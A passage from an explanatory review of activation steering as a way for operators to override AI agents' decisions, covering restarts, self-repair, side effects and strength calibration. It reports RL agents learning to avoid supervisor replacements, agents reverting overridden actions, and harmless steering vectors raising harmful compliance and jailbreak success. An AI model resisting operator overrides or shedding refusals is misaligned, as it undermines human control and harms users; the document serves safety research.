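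The unsteered copy restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on how much text it received, and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer. The steered model, run on the same prompts, restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts helped. The off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and continued steering seems to make it harder to restart and to recover.

The unsteered copy is also in much the same position as an agent after a single override, because the edit is over but the action it caused is still in the transcript. If that action looks wrong in context, the agent might go back on it more often than the 3.8% suggests, without detecting any edit. But agents often don't question such text. Mouseli and Moayedi's agents followed replacement reasoning even when it contradicted the history.

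The researchers then asked why the model could stay on topic after a restart, with the steering still on. Its own recent text might be enough to keep it there. For 447 episodes of resistance, they compared three continuations, all under steering, and scored each for relevance:

| What the model continued from | Average relevance |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt | 8.7 |
| On-topic text from an unsteered run, as long as the model's own corrected text | 30.4 |
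| Its own restart | 54.5 |

In the matched-prefix control, on-topic text raised the score by 21.8 points, compared with 45.8 for the model's own restart. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest could come from internal mechanisms that the restart triggers, or from the wording of the correction, which may guide the model better than generic text.

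Selection could also explain part of the gap. The study defines an episode of resistance as one in which the second attempt was better than the first. If the researchers used that definition to choose the 447 episodes, the third row contains only successes, while the second includes whatever the model produced.

### Features and prompts that change the restart rate

McKenzie and colleagues looked for the internal source of the restarts by comparing the model's activity on prompts paired with the right answer and on prompts paired with the answer to a different question. This gave them 26 candidate features. The table shows what happened in Llama-3.3-70B when they ablated these features during steering, and when they added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic:

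| Condition | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steering, 26 candidate features ablated | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steering, 26 similar random features ablated | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Steering, self-monitoring prompt | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Ablating the 26 features prevented about a quarter of the restarts, while ablating random features prevented none, so the chosen features contribute to restarting. But most restarts still occurred with the 26 ablated, and only about half of these features were more active on mismatched answers. The researchers don't claim to have found a circuit that monitors for errors. A check on 20 new prompts also showed fewer restarts that led to improvement, but the numbers were small, with about 12 such responses without ablation and about 9 with all 26 features ablated.

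The self-monitoring prompt had a much larger effect, making restarts more than four times as common. About half of restarts improved the answer with or without the prompt, so it apparently made the model more willing to start again but no better at recovering. Because the prompt asks for this behavior, the increase doesn't show that the model had become aware of the steering. Telling the model outright that a particular feature was steering it helped less.

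Similarly, after fine-tuning on examples of self-correction, Llama-3.1-8B restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

Many agents already have instructions to check their progress and correct mistakes. These instructions could make an agent more likely to reverse an override, especially one that produced an odd-looking action. This could happen even if the instructions were meant only for ordinary errors.

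### Later layers can offset an edit

A model can also weaken an edit before it writes anything. When researchers disable one part of a language model, later parts often make up for some of the loss, which is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt and observed how the later layers responded.

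After an edit, a later attention layer contributed more to the model's original answer, and some late layers that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. For edits in the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the score the original answer had lost. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads across ordinary text, but described it as imperfect and noisy.

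Self-repair sounds like a reaction to damage, but a newer study suggests that it needs no reaction. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, had four models judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried over half of the effect on the verdict. They set these core neurons to a range of values and measured how much each of 81 later components supported the original verdict. For 68 of them, the support E followed a straight line:

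E = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the core neurons have their normal values, 0 when they favor neither verdict, and −1 when they have the values for the opposite verdict. The constant "own" is the component's support when λ is 0, and γ is fixed for each component. γ was negative in 52 components, so they worked against the core neurons, while the other 16 reinforced them. The researchers had selected components linked to words for truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

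For example, one component in Gemma-2-9B had a support for the original verdict of −2.1 with the core neurons at their normal values and +3.9 with them flipped. A straight line through these points has own = 0.9 and γ = −3. Normally this component pushes slightly against the verdict. When someone flips the core neurons, the same fixed opposition to them pushes back toward the original verdict, so the component doesn't need to detect the edit.

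Flipping the core neurons is the part of this study most like an override. In Gemma, it reduced the average margin in favor of the original verdict by 54%, so that verdict usually still had the higher score. Self-repair could therefore be one reason some single-layer edits fail, though other parts of the model also carry the verdict. When the edit was pushed past a full flip, the opposing components' response leveled off, which suggests that a strong enough edit could overcome them.

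Ahmad and colleagues studied one kind of question and read the verdict at a single token. None of these experiments involved an agent. Self-repair of this kind happens within a single pass through the model's layers. It can make an override fail at the moment of the edit, but it can't explain why an agent takes the new action and then returns to the old one two steps later.

### Making the same choice again

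An agent can return to its first choice simply because the reasons for it are still there. Suppose the shop's agent is about to refund $120, and a single edit makes it look up the order again instead. At the next step, it reads the same customer request, policy and instructions, along with a lookup result confirming that the customer returned the coat. A refund is still the obvious next action, so the agent issues it.

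The agent has not detected the edit or recovered from an error. The edit changed what the agent did at one step but left its goal and information unchanged, so an unedited copy that happened to look up the order twice would probably issue the refund just as readily.

Whether the agent returns to its first choice probably depends on what the forced action changes. A forced search can turn up a page saying the shop doesn't accept opened items, which gives the agent a reason to answer differently. If the edit makes the agent issue store credit, the order's status changes, and a refund may no longer make sense. An edit that only delays an action changes little, so the agent will probably take it later.

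A long task gives the agent many chances to return to its first choice. If the agent had only a 30% chance of issuing a refund at each later step, and the steps were independent, it would still have an 83% chance of issuing one within five steps. An operator who wants to prevent the refund would have to repeat the edit, change the information the agent is using, or block the refund from outside the model.

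The closest evidence comes from the Sokoban network, which usually found a better plan once Taufeeque and colleagues stopped pushing it toward a worse one. The board and the goal had not changed, so the network could do this without remembering its old plan or detecting the interference. Most of the language-model studies end at the edited decision, so an override would count as a success even if the agent reversed it one step later.

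### Training with edits in place

In the cases above, any return to the first choice happens without new training. If a developer keeps overriding an agent's actions during reinforcement learning, the agent may also learn from the overrides. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied agents whose chosen action may be replaced before it takes effect. They showed that agents trained with some learning rules ignore the replacements, while agents trained with others learn to avoid replacements that reduce their reward.

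The difference comes from how each rule estimates the value of an action. Q-learning adds the immediate reward to the value of the best action available in the next situation, whether or not the agent will be allowed to take it. Sarsa, a closely related rule, uses the value of the next recorded action instead. If the developer records the actions actually carried out, Sarsa's estimates include the effect of later replacements.

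Suppose the agent can take its next email from one of two queues. In queue A, its preferred reply earns a reward of 3, but nine times out of ten a supervisor replaces it with a reply that earns 1. In queue B, its reply earns 2 and nobody replaces it. With enough practice, an agent trained with Q-learning values queue A at 3, the reward for the best reply there, and prefers it. An agent trained with Sarsa values queue A at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so it prefers queue B. An agent trained with a method that scores whole strategies by their total reward would also prefer queue B.

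It isn't clear how far this carries over to steering a language model. The theory covers simple learners and actions that someone replaces after the agent has chosen them, whereas steering changes the computation that produces the choice. McKenzie and colleagues trained their model on examples of self-correction with steering switched off, and list training with steering on as future work.

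## What other behaviour changes along with the decision?

An override can produce the intended decision and also affect behaviour the operator didn't mean to change. The shop's agent might search the policy pages as intended, then give a caller's delivery address to someone it would normally have refused. Researchers have measured many such side effects in language models, but nearly always by steering the model toward a general trait at every token and scoring a single answer.

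### Why one direction moves several behaviors

A difference-of-means vector contains everything that differed between the two groups of examples. If the emails that led the agent to search were angrier than the others, the vector includes some of that anger.

Even a clean vector can have side effects, because a model may use the same part of its hidden state for several behaviors. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this happens because models represent more concepts than their hidden states have dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. The paper's experiments don't test this hypothesis.

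At the edited layer, the effect on another behavior is easy to calculate. Suppose the agent withholds an address whenever a score w·h is positive. Steering changes the score to:

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

In the earlier shop example, the steering direction was v = (3, −1) and the agent's state was (1.5, 3). Suppose that whether the agent withholds the address depends on a score, the dot product of its state with w = (−1, 1). Before the edit the score is 1.5, so the agent withholds the address. At α = 0.5, the dose that made it search, the score falls by 2 to −0.5, and the agent gives the address out.

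Adding a vector at a right angle to w, such as (1, 1), leaves this score unchanged, but later layers transform what they receive. If they doubled the first number, the added vector would become (2, 1), which is no longer at a right angle to w, and a similar score at a later layer would fall. So the angle between two directions at the edited layer isn't enough to tell whether steering along one will affect the other.

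### Measuring 67 behaviors at once

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects more broadly than anyone else discussed here. They steered three models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B) toward one behavior at a time and measured all the others. The 67 behaviors included empathy, asking clarifying questions and strictness in refusing. The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behavior and a column for each measured one.

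The researchers computed each steering direction as a difference of means from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at every token of the prompt and the answer. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the directions reliably changed the intended behavior.

To calculate one entry, such as the effect of steering toward thoroughness on how openly the model admits uncertainty, the researchers used 96 prompts. For each prompt they generated four answers at each of five strengths, running from a push away from thoroughness to a push toward it. Another language model scored the 20 answers for openness about uncertainty on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers fitted a straight line to the scores, took its slope, and averaged the slopes over all 96 prompts. Multiplying by the width of the range of strengths gives the effect in points:

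effect = width of range × average slope

If the strengths run from −0.02 to 0.02 and the slope averages 6, the effect across that range is 0.04 × 6 = 0.24 points. With 67 behaviors, 96 prompts and 20 answers per prompt, the matrix required about 128,000 answers per model.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each behavior steered. Most were modest, with a median change of 0.20 to 0.25 points across the full range of strengths. Steering in one direction from the unedited model would typically cause about half that change. A few effects were large. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B toward clear explanations of its policies raised its initiative score by 1.09 points. In a small control experiment, steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

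A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. It ranges from terse responses to elaborate ones with more initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching. Similarly, five different trait vectors all mainly stopped Yap's agent from asking the user questions.

Reply length is a weak signal for operators trying to catch side effects, because it explained at most 19% of the variation in the matrix. In the two Gemma models, the main pattern accounted for less than half of the effect on four core safety behaviors, so refusals could change without the agent's replies becoming noticeably longer.

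A language model assigned all of these scores. A second model's ratings agreed closely with them, but a human rater's met the researchers' standard for agreement on only four of 15 behaviors. The matrix is therefore better evidence that side effects are common than of the exact size of any one of them.

### Why cosine similarity misses some effects

The side effects of steering can differ depending on which of two behaviours is steered. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model more open about uncertainty, but steering toward openness about uncertainty made it less thorough. The usual quick check for side effects compares two steering directions by cosine similarity and assumes that similar directions have similar effects. It can't detect this asymmetry because cosine similarity is the same in either order.

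Here is a made-up version with two numbers per state. The thoroughness direction is (1, 0) and the uncertainty direction is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6 in either order. Suppose steering has these effects:

| Steered toward | Effect on thoroughness | Effect on openness about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Openness about uncertainty | −0.2 | +1.1 |

A rule that uses only the cosine has to give the same prediction for +0.5 and −0.2, so whether it predicts an increase or a decrease, it is wrong about one of them.

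Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18 to 26% had opposite signs. These reversals replicated well when Ong and colleagues checked each half of the prompts separately. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in held-out effects, and the best of several refined versions explained 23%.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

The researchers' own forecast multiplies the steering direction v of the steered behavior by a probe r, which detects the affected behavior in ordinary text. In the made-up example, suppose the probe for thoroughness is (1, −1) and the probe for openness about uncertainty is (0.5, 1). The forecast effect of steering thoroughness on openness is then 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 0.5, and the forecast effect of steering openness on thoroughness is 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2. The cosine is the same for both effects.

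The forecast also has to allow for the layers in between. The researchers steered Gemma-3-4B at layer 16 and placed the probes at layer 20. They recorded both layers as the unedited model wrote ordinary answers, then fitted a matrix W that predicts the later state from the earlier one. The forecast is:

predicted effect = (Wv)·r

Fitting W and the probes took between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per model, about a hundredth of what the full matrix needs.

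Among the 10% of effects that the method predicted would be largest, it got the direction right in 68 to 78% of cases, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common direction was right in 50 to 58%. Cosine similarity did almost as well as the method, with 66%, 75% and 67% for the three models against 68%, 78% and 71%, and each of these differences could be due to chance. A symmetric rule like cosine can still do fairly well overall because opposite-signed pairs are a minority. The method did better at ranking a new direction's effects on all the other behaviors, with an average correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 against 0.14 to 0.28.

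An operator who checked only the tenth of side effects predicted to be largest would miss most of the largest ones, because that group included only about a fifth of the effects that turned out to be in the largest tenth. The size of an effect depended mainly on how easily any steering changes the affected behavior, and finding that out requires steering the model many times.

### When harmless aims weaken refusals

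The most worrying side effect is that a model starts complying with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer could cause this while only trying to make a product more useful. They steered three chat models toward complying with harmless requests, or toward writing answers in JSON, a structured data format, then gave them 400 harmful requests.

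Steering Llama-3-8B toward compliance reduced its refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0%, but raised its rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%. This is not very surprising, since a vector built to suppress refusals can also suppress justified ones. However, harmful answers also increased with a vector unrelated to refusal. Steering Llama-2-7B toward valid JSON raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74% and the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 11.5%.

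Like the ask-or-act edit described earlier, the JSON edit sets the component along one direction to a chosen value instead of adding a fixed amount. The value here is the average for prompts that ask for JSON. This also makes the edit closer to a careful override than the strength of the result might suggest.

Both kinds of steering also made automated attacks on the models more successful. One method of rewriting harmful requests succeeded against Llama-2-7B in 77% of cases without steering, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector.

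Even a direction with no meaning can weaken refusals. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) reported that random vectors raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%, and that sparse-autoencoder features for harmless concepts raised it by a further 2 to 4 percentage points. The later conference version gives a lower range for random vectors, 1 to 13%, and describes the harmless features as comparable to them, so it still supports the main finding but no longer supports the claim that meaningful features weaken refusals more than random vectors do.

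This seems to conflict with Ong and colleagues' control, in which random directions had almost no effect. The difference is probably due to the size of the added vectors. Korznikov and colleagues added vectors 0.75 to 2 times as long as the average hidden state, while the calibrated strengths in the two Gemma models never exceeded a tenth of a typical state's length. A small random vector may well be harmless even though a very large one isn't.

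Other safety behavior can change too. Siu and colleagues steered three small models to reduce hallucination, bias or refusals, and measured the effects on 18 datasets. Reasoning ability changed by less than 2 points on average. Social behavior, such as flattering the user, and moral and political judgments changed most. Steering against refusals removed a safeguard on purpose, so those results are weak evidence about edits with harmless aims. But reducing hallucination is a harmless aim, and steering for it shifted political answers by up to 28 points to the left in one case and 25 to the right in another. Steering Llama-3.1-8B to stop contradicting the text it had been given also made it more biased and partly willing to answer harmful requests.

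### Can overlap with refusal predict the damage?

If steering weakens refusals by pushing against a known refusal direction, an operator could check for this before using a vector. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found strong evidence that it does. They steered six models toward traits such as openness and measured how often a simple attack got a harmful answer. In five of the six, a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in its effect on the attack's success rate. Attacks succeeded more often with vectors that pointed away from refusal and less often with vectors that pointed toward it. One vector that pointed toward refusal also made a model refuse many harmless requests.

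Ong and colleagues found no link between a vector's cosine with refusal and its measured effect on refusal. The correlation in their matrices was between −0.10 and −0.02, and it would need to be clearly positive for the cosine to be a useful check.

Li and colleagues counted harmful answers under attack, while Ong and colleagues scored how strictly the model refused across a mixture of ordinary and borderline requests. The result above from Li and colleagues comes from the attack with the clearest effect. Their statistics are also consistent with only about nine vectors per model, compared with about 50 in the study by Ong and colleagues.

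A vector that points strongly away from the refusal direction is suspect, but a small overlap with that direction is no evidence that a vector is safe. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost always nearly perpendicular to any particular direction, including refusal, yet adding large random vectors still prevented refusals.

### Steering only when it is needed

Conditional steering applies the vector only when the hidden state passes a check. In the version that Siu and colleagues tested, the software steers if the cosine similarity between the prompt's activations and a stored condition vector is above a threshold.

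The standard setup already had a different safeguard, which rejected any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without it, steering removed refusals and reduced hallucination more effectively, but side effects often more than doubled. Replacing it with the condition kept the gain on refusals, and side effects stayed close to the standard level. The condition worked poorly for bias because the test questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold, so the software steered when it shouldn't have. Reducing hallucination also still damaged Llama with the condition.

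Conditional steering best preserves behavior on inputs where the edit never happens, as *REACT*'s gate did for ordinary instructions. It helps less with an override, because the condition is met at the step where the operator wants the agent to search, and the vector is added with all its side effects.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, tested a gradual version in agents that worked through whole tasks. Several agents wrote software together in fixed roles, and sometimes one did another's job, as when a code reviewer rewrote the code. At every generated token, a probe estimated the probability p that the agent was overstepping its role, and this scaled the edit:

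h′ = h + αpv

On one system, the share of tasks with any overstepping fell from 43% to 8%. Across the two systems the researchers tested, software quality rose by 10 to 11%, and the agents used 27 to 39% fewer tokens. This is unusually good evidence that an agent can still finish its work after repeated activation edits. The edits targeted a trait, role adherence, and the researchers measured only role adherence, software quality and token use, so they would not have detected a change in refusals or honesty.

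### Removing the harmful part of the vector

Another remedy is to change the vector itself. Orthogonalization removes its overlap with a direction that the operator wants to protect. If r is a protected direction of length one, the new vector is:

v′ = v − (v·r)r

In the shop example, removing the part of (3, −1) that lies along w leaves (1, 1). Adding this vector no longer lowers the score for withholding the address, but it also moves the agent less toward searching. At α = 0.5 the agent now answers from memory, and the operator has to raise α to about 1.75 to get a search, five times the previous minimum.

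When Li and colleagues removed the overlap with refusal from real vectors, the side effect, a change in harmful compliance, shrank by only 11 to 25% on average, depending on the model. They suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, of which they removed one, or that later layers may rebuild the removed component. The experiment measured only harmful compliance, so it doesn't show how much of the intended trait survived.

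*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a more successful approach. It searches for the part of the vector that damages safety and removes it, while preserving the intended effect and keeping refusals of harmless requests below a limit. The method substantially reduced the loss of safety in several settings. This suggests that much of the damage can be separated from the useful effect, even though the single refusal direction doesn't capture it.

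*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) observes that disturbing some directions in the hidden state does more damage than disturbing others. Its method searches for the least disruptive edit that moves the state a set amount toward the target without changing the state's length. Xiong and colleagues tried the simpler approach of including harmful prompts in the data they used to build the compliance vector. In a preliminary test, this reduced the loss of safety and kept the model helpful on harmless requests.

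Most of these methods protect behavior that someone has thought to specify, usually refusals. An operator could add honesty, privacy and other behaviors. But if most side effects come from a few shared patterns, as in Ong and colleagues' matrices, each addition may remove more of the effect the operator wants.

### Would a shorter edit do less damage?

An override may need only one edit, so it might have fewer side effects than steering at every token. Siu and colleagues suggest that editing fewer tokens could narrow the effects, but they didn't test this separately from the other differences between their methods. Zhu and Zhu found that steering at one to five tokens reduced accuracy less than steering throughout.

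A short edit can still do damage if it comes at a sensitive point. Xiong and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of steered and unsteered models and found the largest differences in the first few tokens of the answer, where a model typically begins to refuse or comply and then tends to continue that way. In *REACT*, one edit near the start of the reasoning made most unsafe responses safe. An edit at the same point could presumably make safe responses unsafe by accident.

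The tool-use adapter described at the beginning edited only one hidden state per request, yet the resulting calls named the wrong tool more often. If an override had the same effect on the shop's agent, the agent might search as intended but look in the order database instead of the policy pages.

Nobody has measured how one brief edit inside an agent affects a wide range of its behaviors, so an operator can't use figures from single answers to estimate how large the side effects would be. They could be smaller than in single answers because the edit is brief, but even one side effect could do lasting harm if it leads the agent to give out a customer's address.

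## How strong should the edit be, and does a strength chosen in chat work in an agent?

As the earlier two-number example showed, an edit can be too weak to change the agent's choice or so strong that the output may break down. In a real model, researchers can't calculate these limits from the vector alone, so they try many strengths and record what happens at each.

### The dose-response curve

Plotting the effect of an edit against its strength gives a dose-response curve, a term from pharmacology. The curve is usually S-shaped, and a common formula for it is:

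E(α) = Eₘₐₓ / (1 + (EC50/α)ⁿ)

E is the effect, such as the share of cases in which the edit makes the agent search. Eₘₐₓ is the largest effect the edit can have, and n sets how steep the curve is. EC50, the midpoint, is the strength that produces half the maximum effect. If the midpoint is 5, n is 4 and the maximum is 100%, the edit makes the agent search in 6% of cases at a strength of 2.5, 50% at 5, and 94% at 10.

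The midpoint is a poor setting for an override, because the override would fail half the time. In this example, it needs a strength of about 10.4 to succeed in 95% of cases. Whether the operator can go that high depends on a second curve, which shows the share of outputs that stay coherent at each strength. If half the outputs are broken at a strength of 9, no strength is both reliable and usable. Yap's agent worked at strength 2 but stopped calling tools at strength 5. A strength just short of full effect also has a drawback, since McKenzie and colleagues' model restarted its answers most often at intermediate strengths.

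Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived the S-shape mathematically for a simplified model, then steered eleven real models toward concepts such as joy and lying. As the strength increased, the presence of the concept in the output mostly followed an S-curve. Most individual words related to the concept became more probable, peaked and then declined, while a few kept rising until they dominated. The useful range of strengths is below the point where those few words dominate.

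At extreme strengths the output no longer depends on the prompt, because a model rescales each hidden state to a standard size before using it. Suppose two customers' emails put the shop's agent in states (1.5, 3) and (0, 5). Adding v = (3, −1) at α = 100 gives (301.5, −97) and (300, −95). Scaled to length one, these become (0.95, −0.31) and (0.95, −0.30), so the difference between the emails almost disappears. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that when the edit applies to every token, the next-token probabilities approach values that depend only on the vector as α grows.

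They also showed that in their simplified model even a weak edit makes predictions slightly worse. For small strengths the loss grows with α², so halving the strength cuts the loss to about a quarter. The same pattern appeared in the real models. The researchers suggest first finding the strength at which output collapses, then searching below it for the strength that gives the strongest effect while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit.

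### Setting a limit on the damage

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested whether strengths chosen under such a limit stay within it on new questions. Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters toward and away from seven traits, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), for a total of 56 combinations of model, trait and direction.

Three benchmarks were protected: MMLU for academic knowledge, ARC-Challenge for science questions, and HellaSwag for common sense about everyday events. For each combination, Raj chose the strength that changed the trait most without lowering accuracy on any of the three by more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The rule used the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval. If accuracy appeared to fall by 0.5 points but the interval allowed for a fall of 2, the strength failed the 1-point limit and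 passed the 3-point one. Raj then fixed each choice and tested it on new questions:

| Allowed loss | Combinations where some edit met the limit | Edits that still worked and met the limit on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (73%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (77%) |

Most failures came from missing the limit on damage. The traits increased by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the questions used to choose the strength and 12.4 on new ones, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Some failures at the 1-point limit may reflect measurement uncertainty, since the pessimistic end of an uncertainty interval can fall outside such a tight limit even when the model has lost nothing.

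Losses were larger on tests outside the protected set. With the strengths chosen under the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell by 10.2 points on average, though Raj used only 64 of its questions and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 combinations. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6% on a set of Wikipedia articles. An operator who protects only general knowledge could therefore miss damage to other skills an agent needs. For example, the tool-use adapter made the model worse at writing tool calls in a valid format.

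Raj had chosen the strengths using questions with two possible answers, and they carried over unevenly when the models wrote freely. Another language model scored the free answers from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed the trait:

| Trait | Steered away | No edit | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

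Steering away from hallucination seems to have slightly increased it. These scores come from 24 prompts per trait, and no human checked them. They exclude 12 sets of answers in which Llama 3.1 was still generating text after 4,096 tokens, a breakdown that wouldn't show up on a two-choice question.

### The same edit in chat and in an agent

All of these tests used single answers. One researcher has measured how the effects of the same edits change with strength in chat and in an agent, using six models. The model received each request directly in chat, while the agent version put the same request inside a longer prompt that told the model to alternate between reasoning, tool calls and results, with simulated tools that returned fixed values. The vectors came from chat and made the model refuse either more or less often. The researcher tested eight combinations of model and direction on 200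 requests each.

For Qwen2.5-7B steered toward refusal, the midpoint fell from 33.0 in chat to 20.6 in the agent. An operator who reused the chat midpoint would apply 1.6 times the agent's midpoint, so the effect would be larger than intended and the strength would be closer to the point where output breaks down. For Llama-3.1-8B, also steered toward refusal, the midpoint rose from 4.8 to 5.9, so the chat setting would be too weak. The two models' midpoints aren't comparable with each other because their hidden states and vectors have different lengths.

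The researcher excluded two of the eight combinations. Among the other six, the midpoint fell in four, rose in one and didn't clearly change in one. The rise, in Llama, was no longer statistically clear under a stricter rule about which strengths to include. The evidence that midpoints move is therefore stronger than the evidence that they move in both directions.

Broken output can look like a shift, as it did in one excluded combination. When the researcher steered OLMo-2-7B toward refusal, the agent's midpoint also appeared to be higher. But at a strength of 43, none of the 200 chat responses was coherent, so the analysis software dropped that strength from the chat curve. It kept the strength in the agent's curve because two of the agent's responses were coherent. The software couldn't calculate the uncertainty from two responses, and a flaw in the code then gave that point the most weight.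 As a result, the two curves were fitted over different ranges of strengths, and the agent's curve depended heavily on two responses.

### Why one strength isn't enough to compare them

A simpler test would measure the effect at one strength in both settings and divide the agent's result by the chat result. But the same ratio can come from two different changes. In this made-up example, the chat curve has a midpoint of 5. Agent A has the same maximum but a midpoint of 6. Agent B has the same midpoint but can reach only 65% of the chat maximum. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the edit works:

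| Strength | Chat | Agent A (shifted curve) | Agent B (weaker curve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 33 | 33 |
| 10 | 94 | 89 | 61 |
| 20 | 100 | 99 | 65 |

At a strength of 5, the ratio is 0.65 for both agents. Raising the strength by a fifth makes agent A match the chat result at every point on the curve. Agent B needs a strength of about 6.8 to match the 50% that chat reaches at 5. Agent B can't match a chat result above 65% at any strength, and raising the strength further only brings it closer to breaking down.

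The researcher made this mistake in an earlier version of the work, reporting ratios from 0.43 to 2.00 and concluding that agents amplify steering in some models and weaken it in others. In the fuller sweeps, the ratio could be scored for five combinations, and in all five it was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. Shifting the chat curve sideways also fitted the agent data better than changing its height in all five, although the shifted curve did not match the agent's curve exactly.

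Being able to predict the shift would save an operator a lot of testing. The researcher tried to predict it from the model's activations, without generating any text. On four cases already measured, the predictions were off by an average of 0.28, compared with 9.39 for guessing the average shift. The researcher then recorded a prediction for a new model before testing it, and it failed both criteria set in advance, so a formula that closely fits four known cases may still predict new ones poorly.

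This work needs independent replication. It has a single author, and an automated AI research system designed and ran most of the experiments. The author lists several corrections, including that the main curves don't subtract the effect of random vectors. Subtracting it changed the direction or statistical clarity of the shift in three of the eight combinations. The chat prompt also contained an instruction to comply that the agent's prompt lacked, so the agent format may not explain the whole difference. Refusal is a general behavior, and nobody has measured both curves for a particular task decision, such as whether to search the returns policy.

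### What to recalibrate, and when

**A new model.** Changing the model means starting again. Raj found that steering worked best around layers 11 to 16 of 32 in three models, but around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5. To compare strengths across models, Raj used the length of the added vector relative to a typical hidden state:

relative strength = |α| × length of v / typical length of h

If v has length 2 and a typical state has length 40, then α = 4 gives a relative strength of 0.2. Relative strength puts the numbers on a common scale, but two models can still respond differently at 0.2, even if they are closely related. Liu and Sreedhar found in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* that a direction that controlled cognitive biases in an ordinary chat model didn't transfer cleanly to a related model trained to reason.

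The chat-to-agent experiments tested the effect of a new prompt format in an agent. On Qwen2.5-7B, the researcher added the parts of the agent prompt one at a time. The instruction to alternate between reasoning, actions and results accounted for nearly all of the change in the ratio, while the agent's job title, the tool descriptions and the running loop made no clear difference. But this test used the ratio at one strength, which has all the problems described above.

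When an agent gets new tools, the vector may need replacing as well as the strength. In their tool-switching experiments, Wu and colleagues found that building the vectors from reworded requests made almost no difference, but renaming the tools made steering less effective. Rebuilding the vectors with the new names recovered much of the loss. The edit never switched the model between send_email and send_message, whose vectors were nearly parallel. If the shop's agent has one tool for searching policies and another for searching help pages, an operator may have trouble steering it between them. These tests covered single tool calls, not a running agent.

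**A later step.** Nobody has measured a separate dose-response curve for each step of a task, but there is reason to expect the curve to move. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats text and steering as two sources of evidence that add together:

log-odds of the behavior = evidence from the text + a × α

The log-odds are zero when the model is equally likely to show the behavior or not, and a is a constant. Suppose the shop's agent starts with log-odds of −2 for searching and a = 1. A strength of 3 raises the log-odds to 1, so the agent searches 73% of the time. If it then writes another paragraph in favor of answering from memory, the starting log-odds might fall to −4. The same edit now makes it search only 27% of the time, and the midpoint, the strength at which it searches half the time, has doubled from 2 to 4. This formula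 closely matched the combined effect of prompt examples and steering on the personas that language models adopted. With very long prompts, however, the examples had already pushed the behavior close to its maximum, so steering could add little.

The effect of an edit may also depend on the kind of step. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, hidden states at reasoning steps were nearly perpendicular to the tool-use vector, while those at tool-call steps were spread widely on both sides. In the chat-to-agent work, steering Qwen2.5-7B only until the first tool result had an effect of 42.0 percentage points, compared with 47.5 for steering throughout. Steering only after that result had no effect. Perhaps earlier steps had already determined whether the model would refuse, in which case a higher strength at the later step might not have helped.

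An operator could also adjust the strength during the task instead of fixing it beforehand. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) sets it separately for each token. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) predicts from the first six generated tokens whether an edit will be too weak, successful or too strong. Its method correctly identified 87 to 93% of the edits that were too strong, but misclassified 20 to 37% of the successful ones as too weak. Software that raised the strength whenever an edit was predicted to be too weak would therefore sometimes push a working edit too far. The method also compares steered with unsteered hidden states, so each check in an agent would require an unedited run alongside the edited one.

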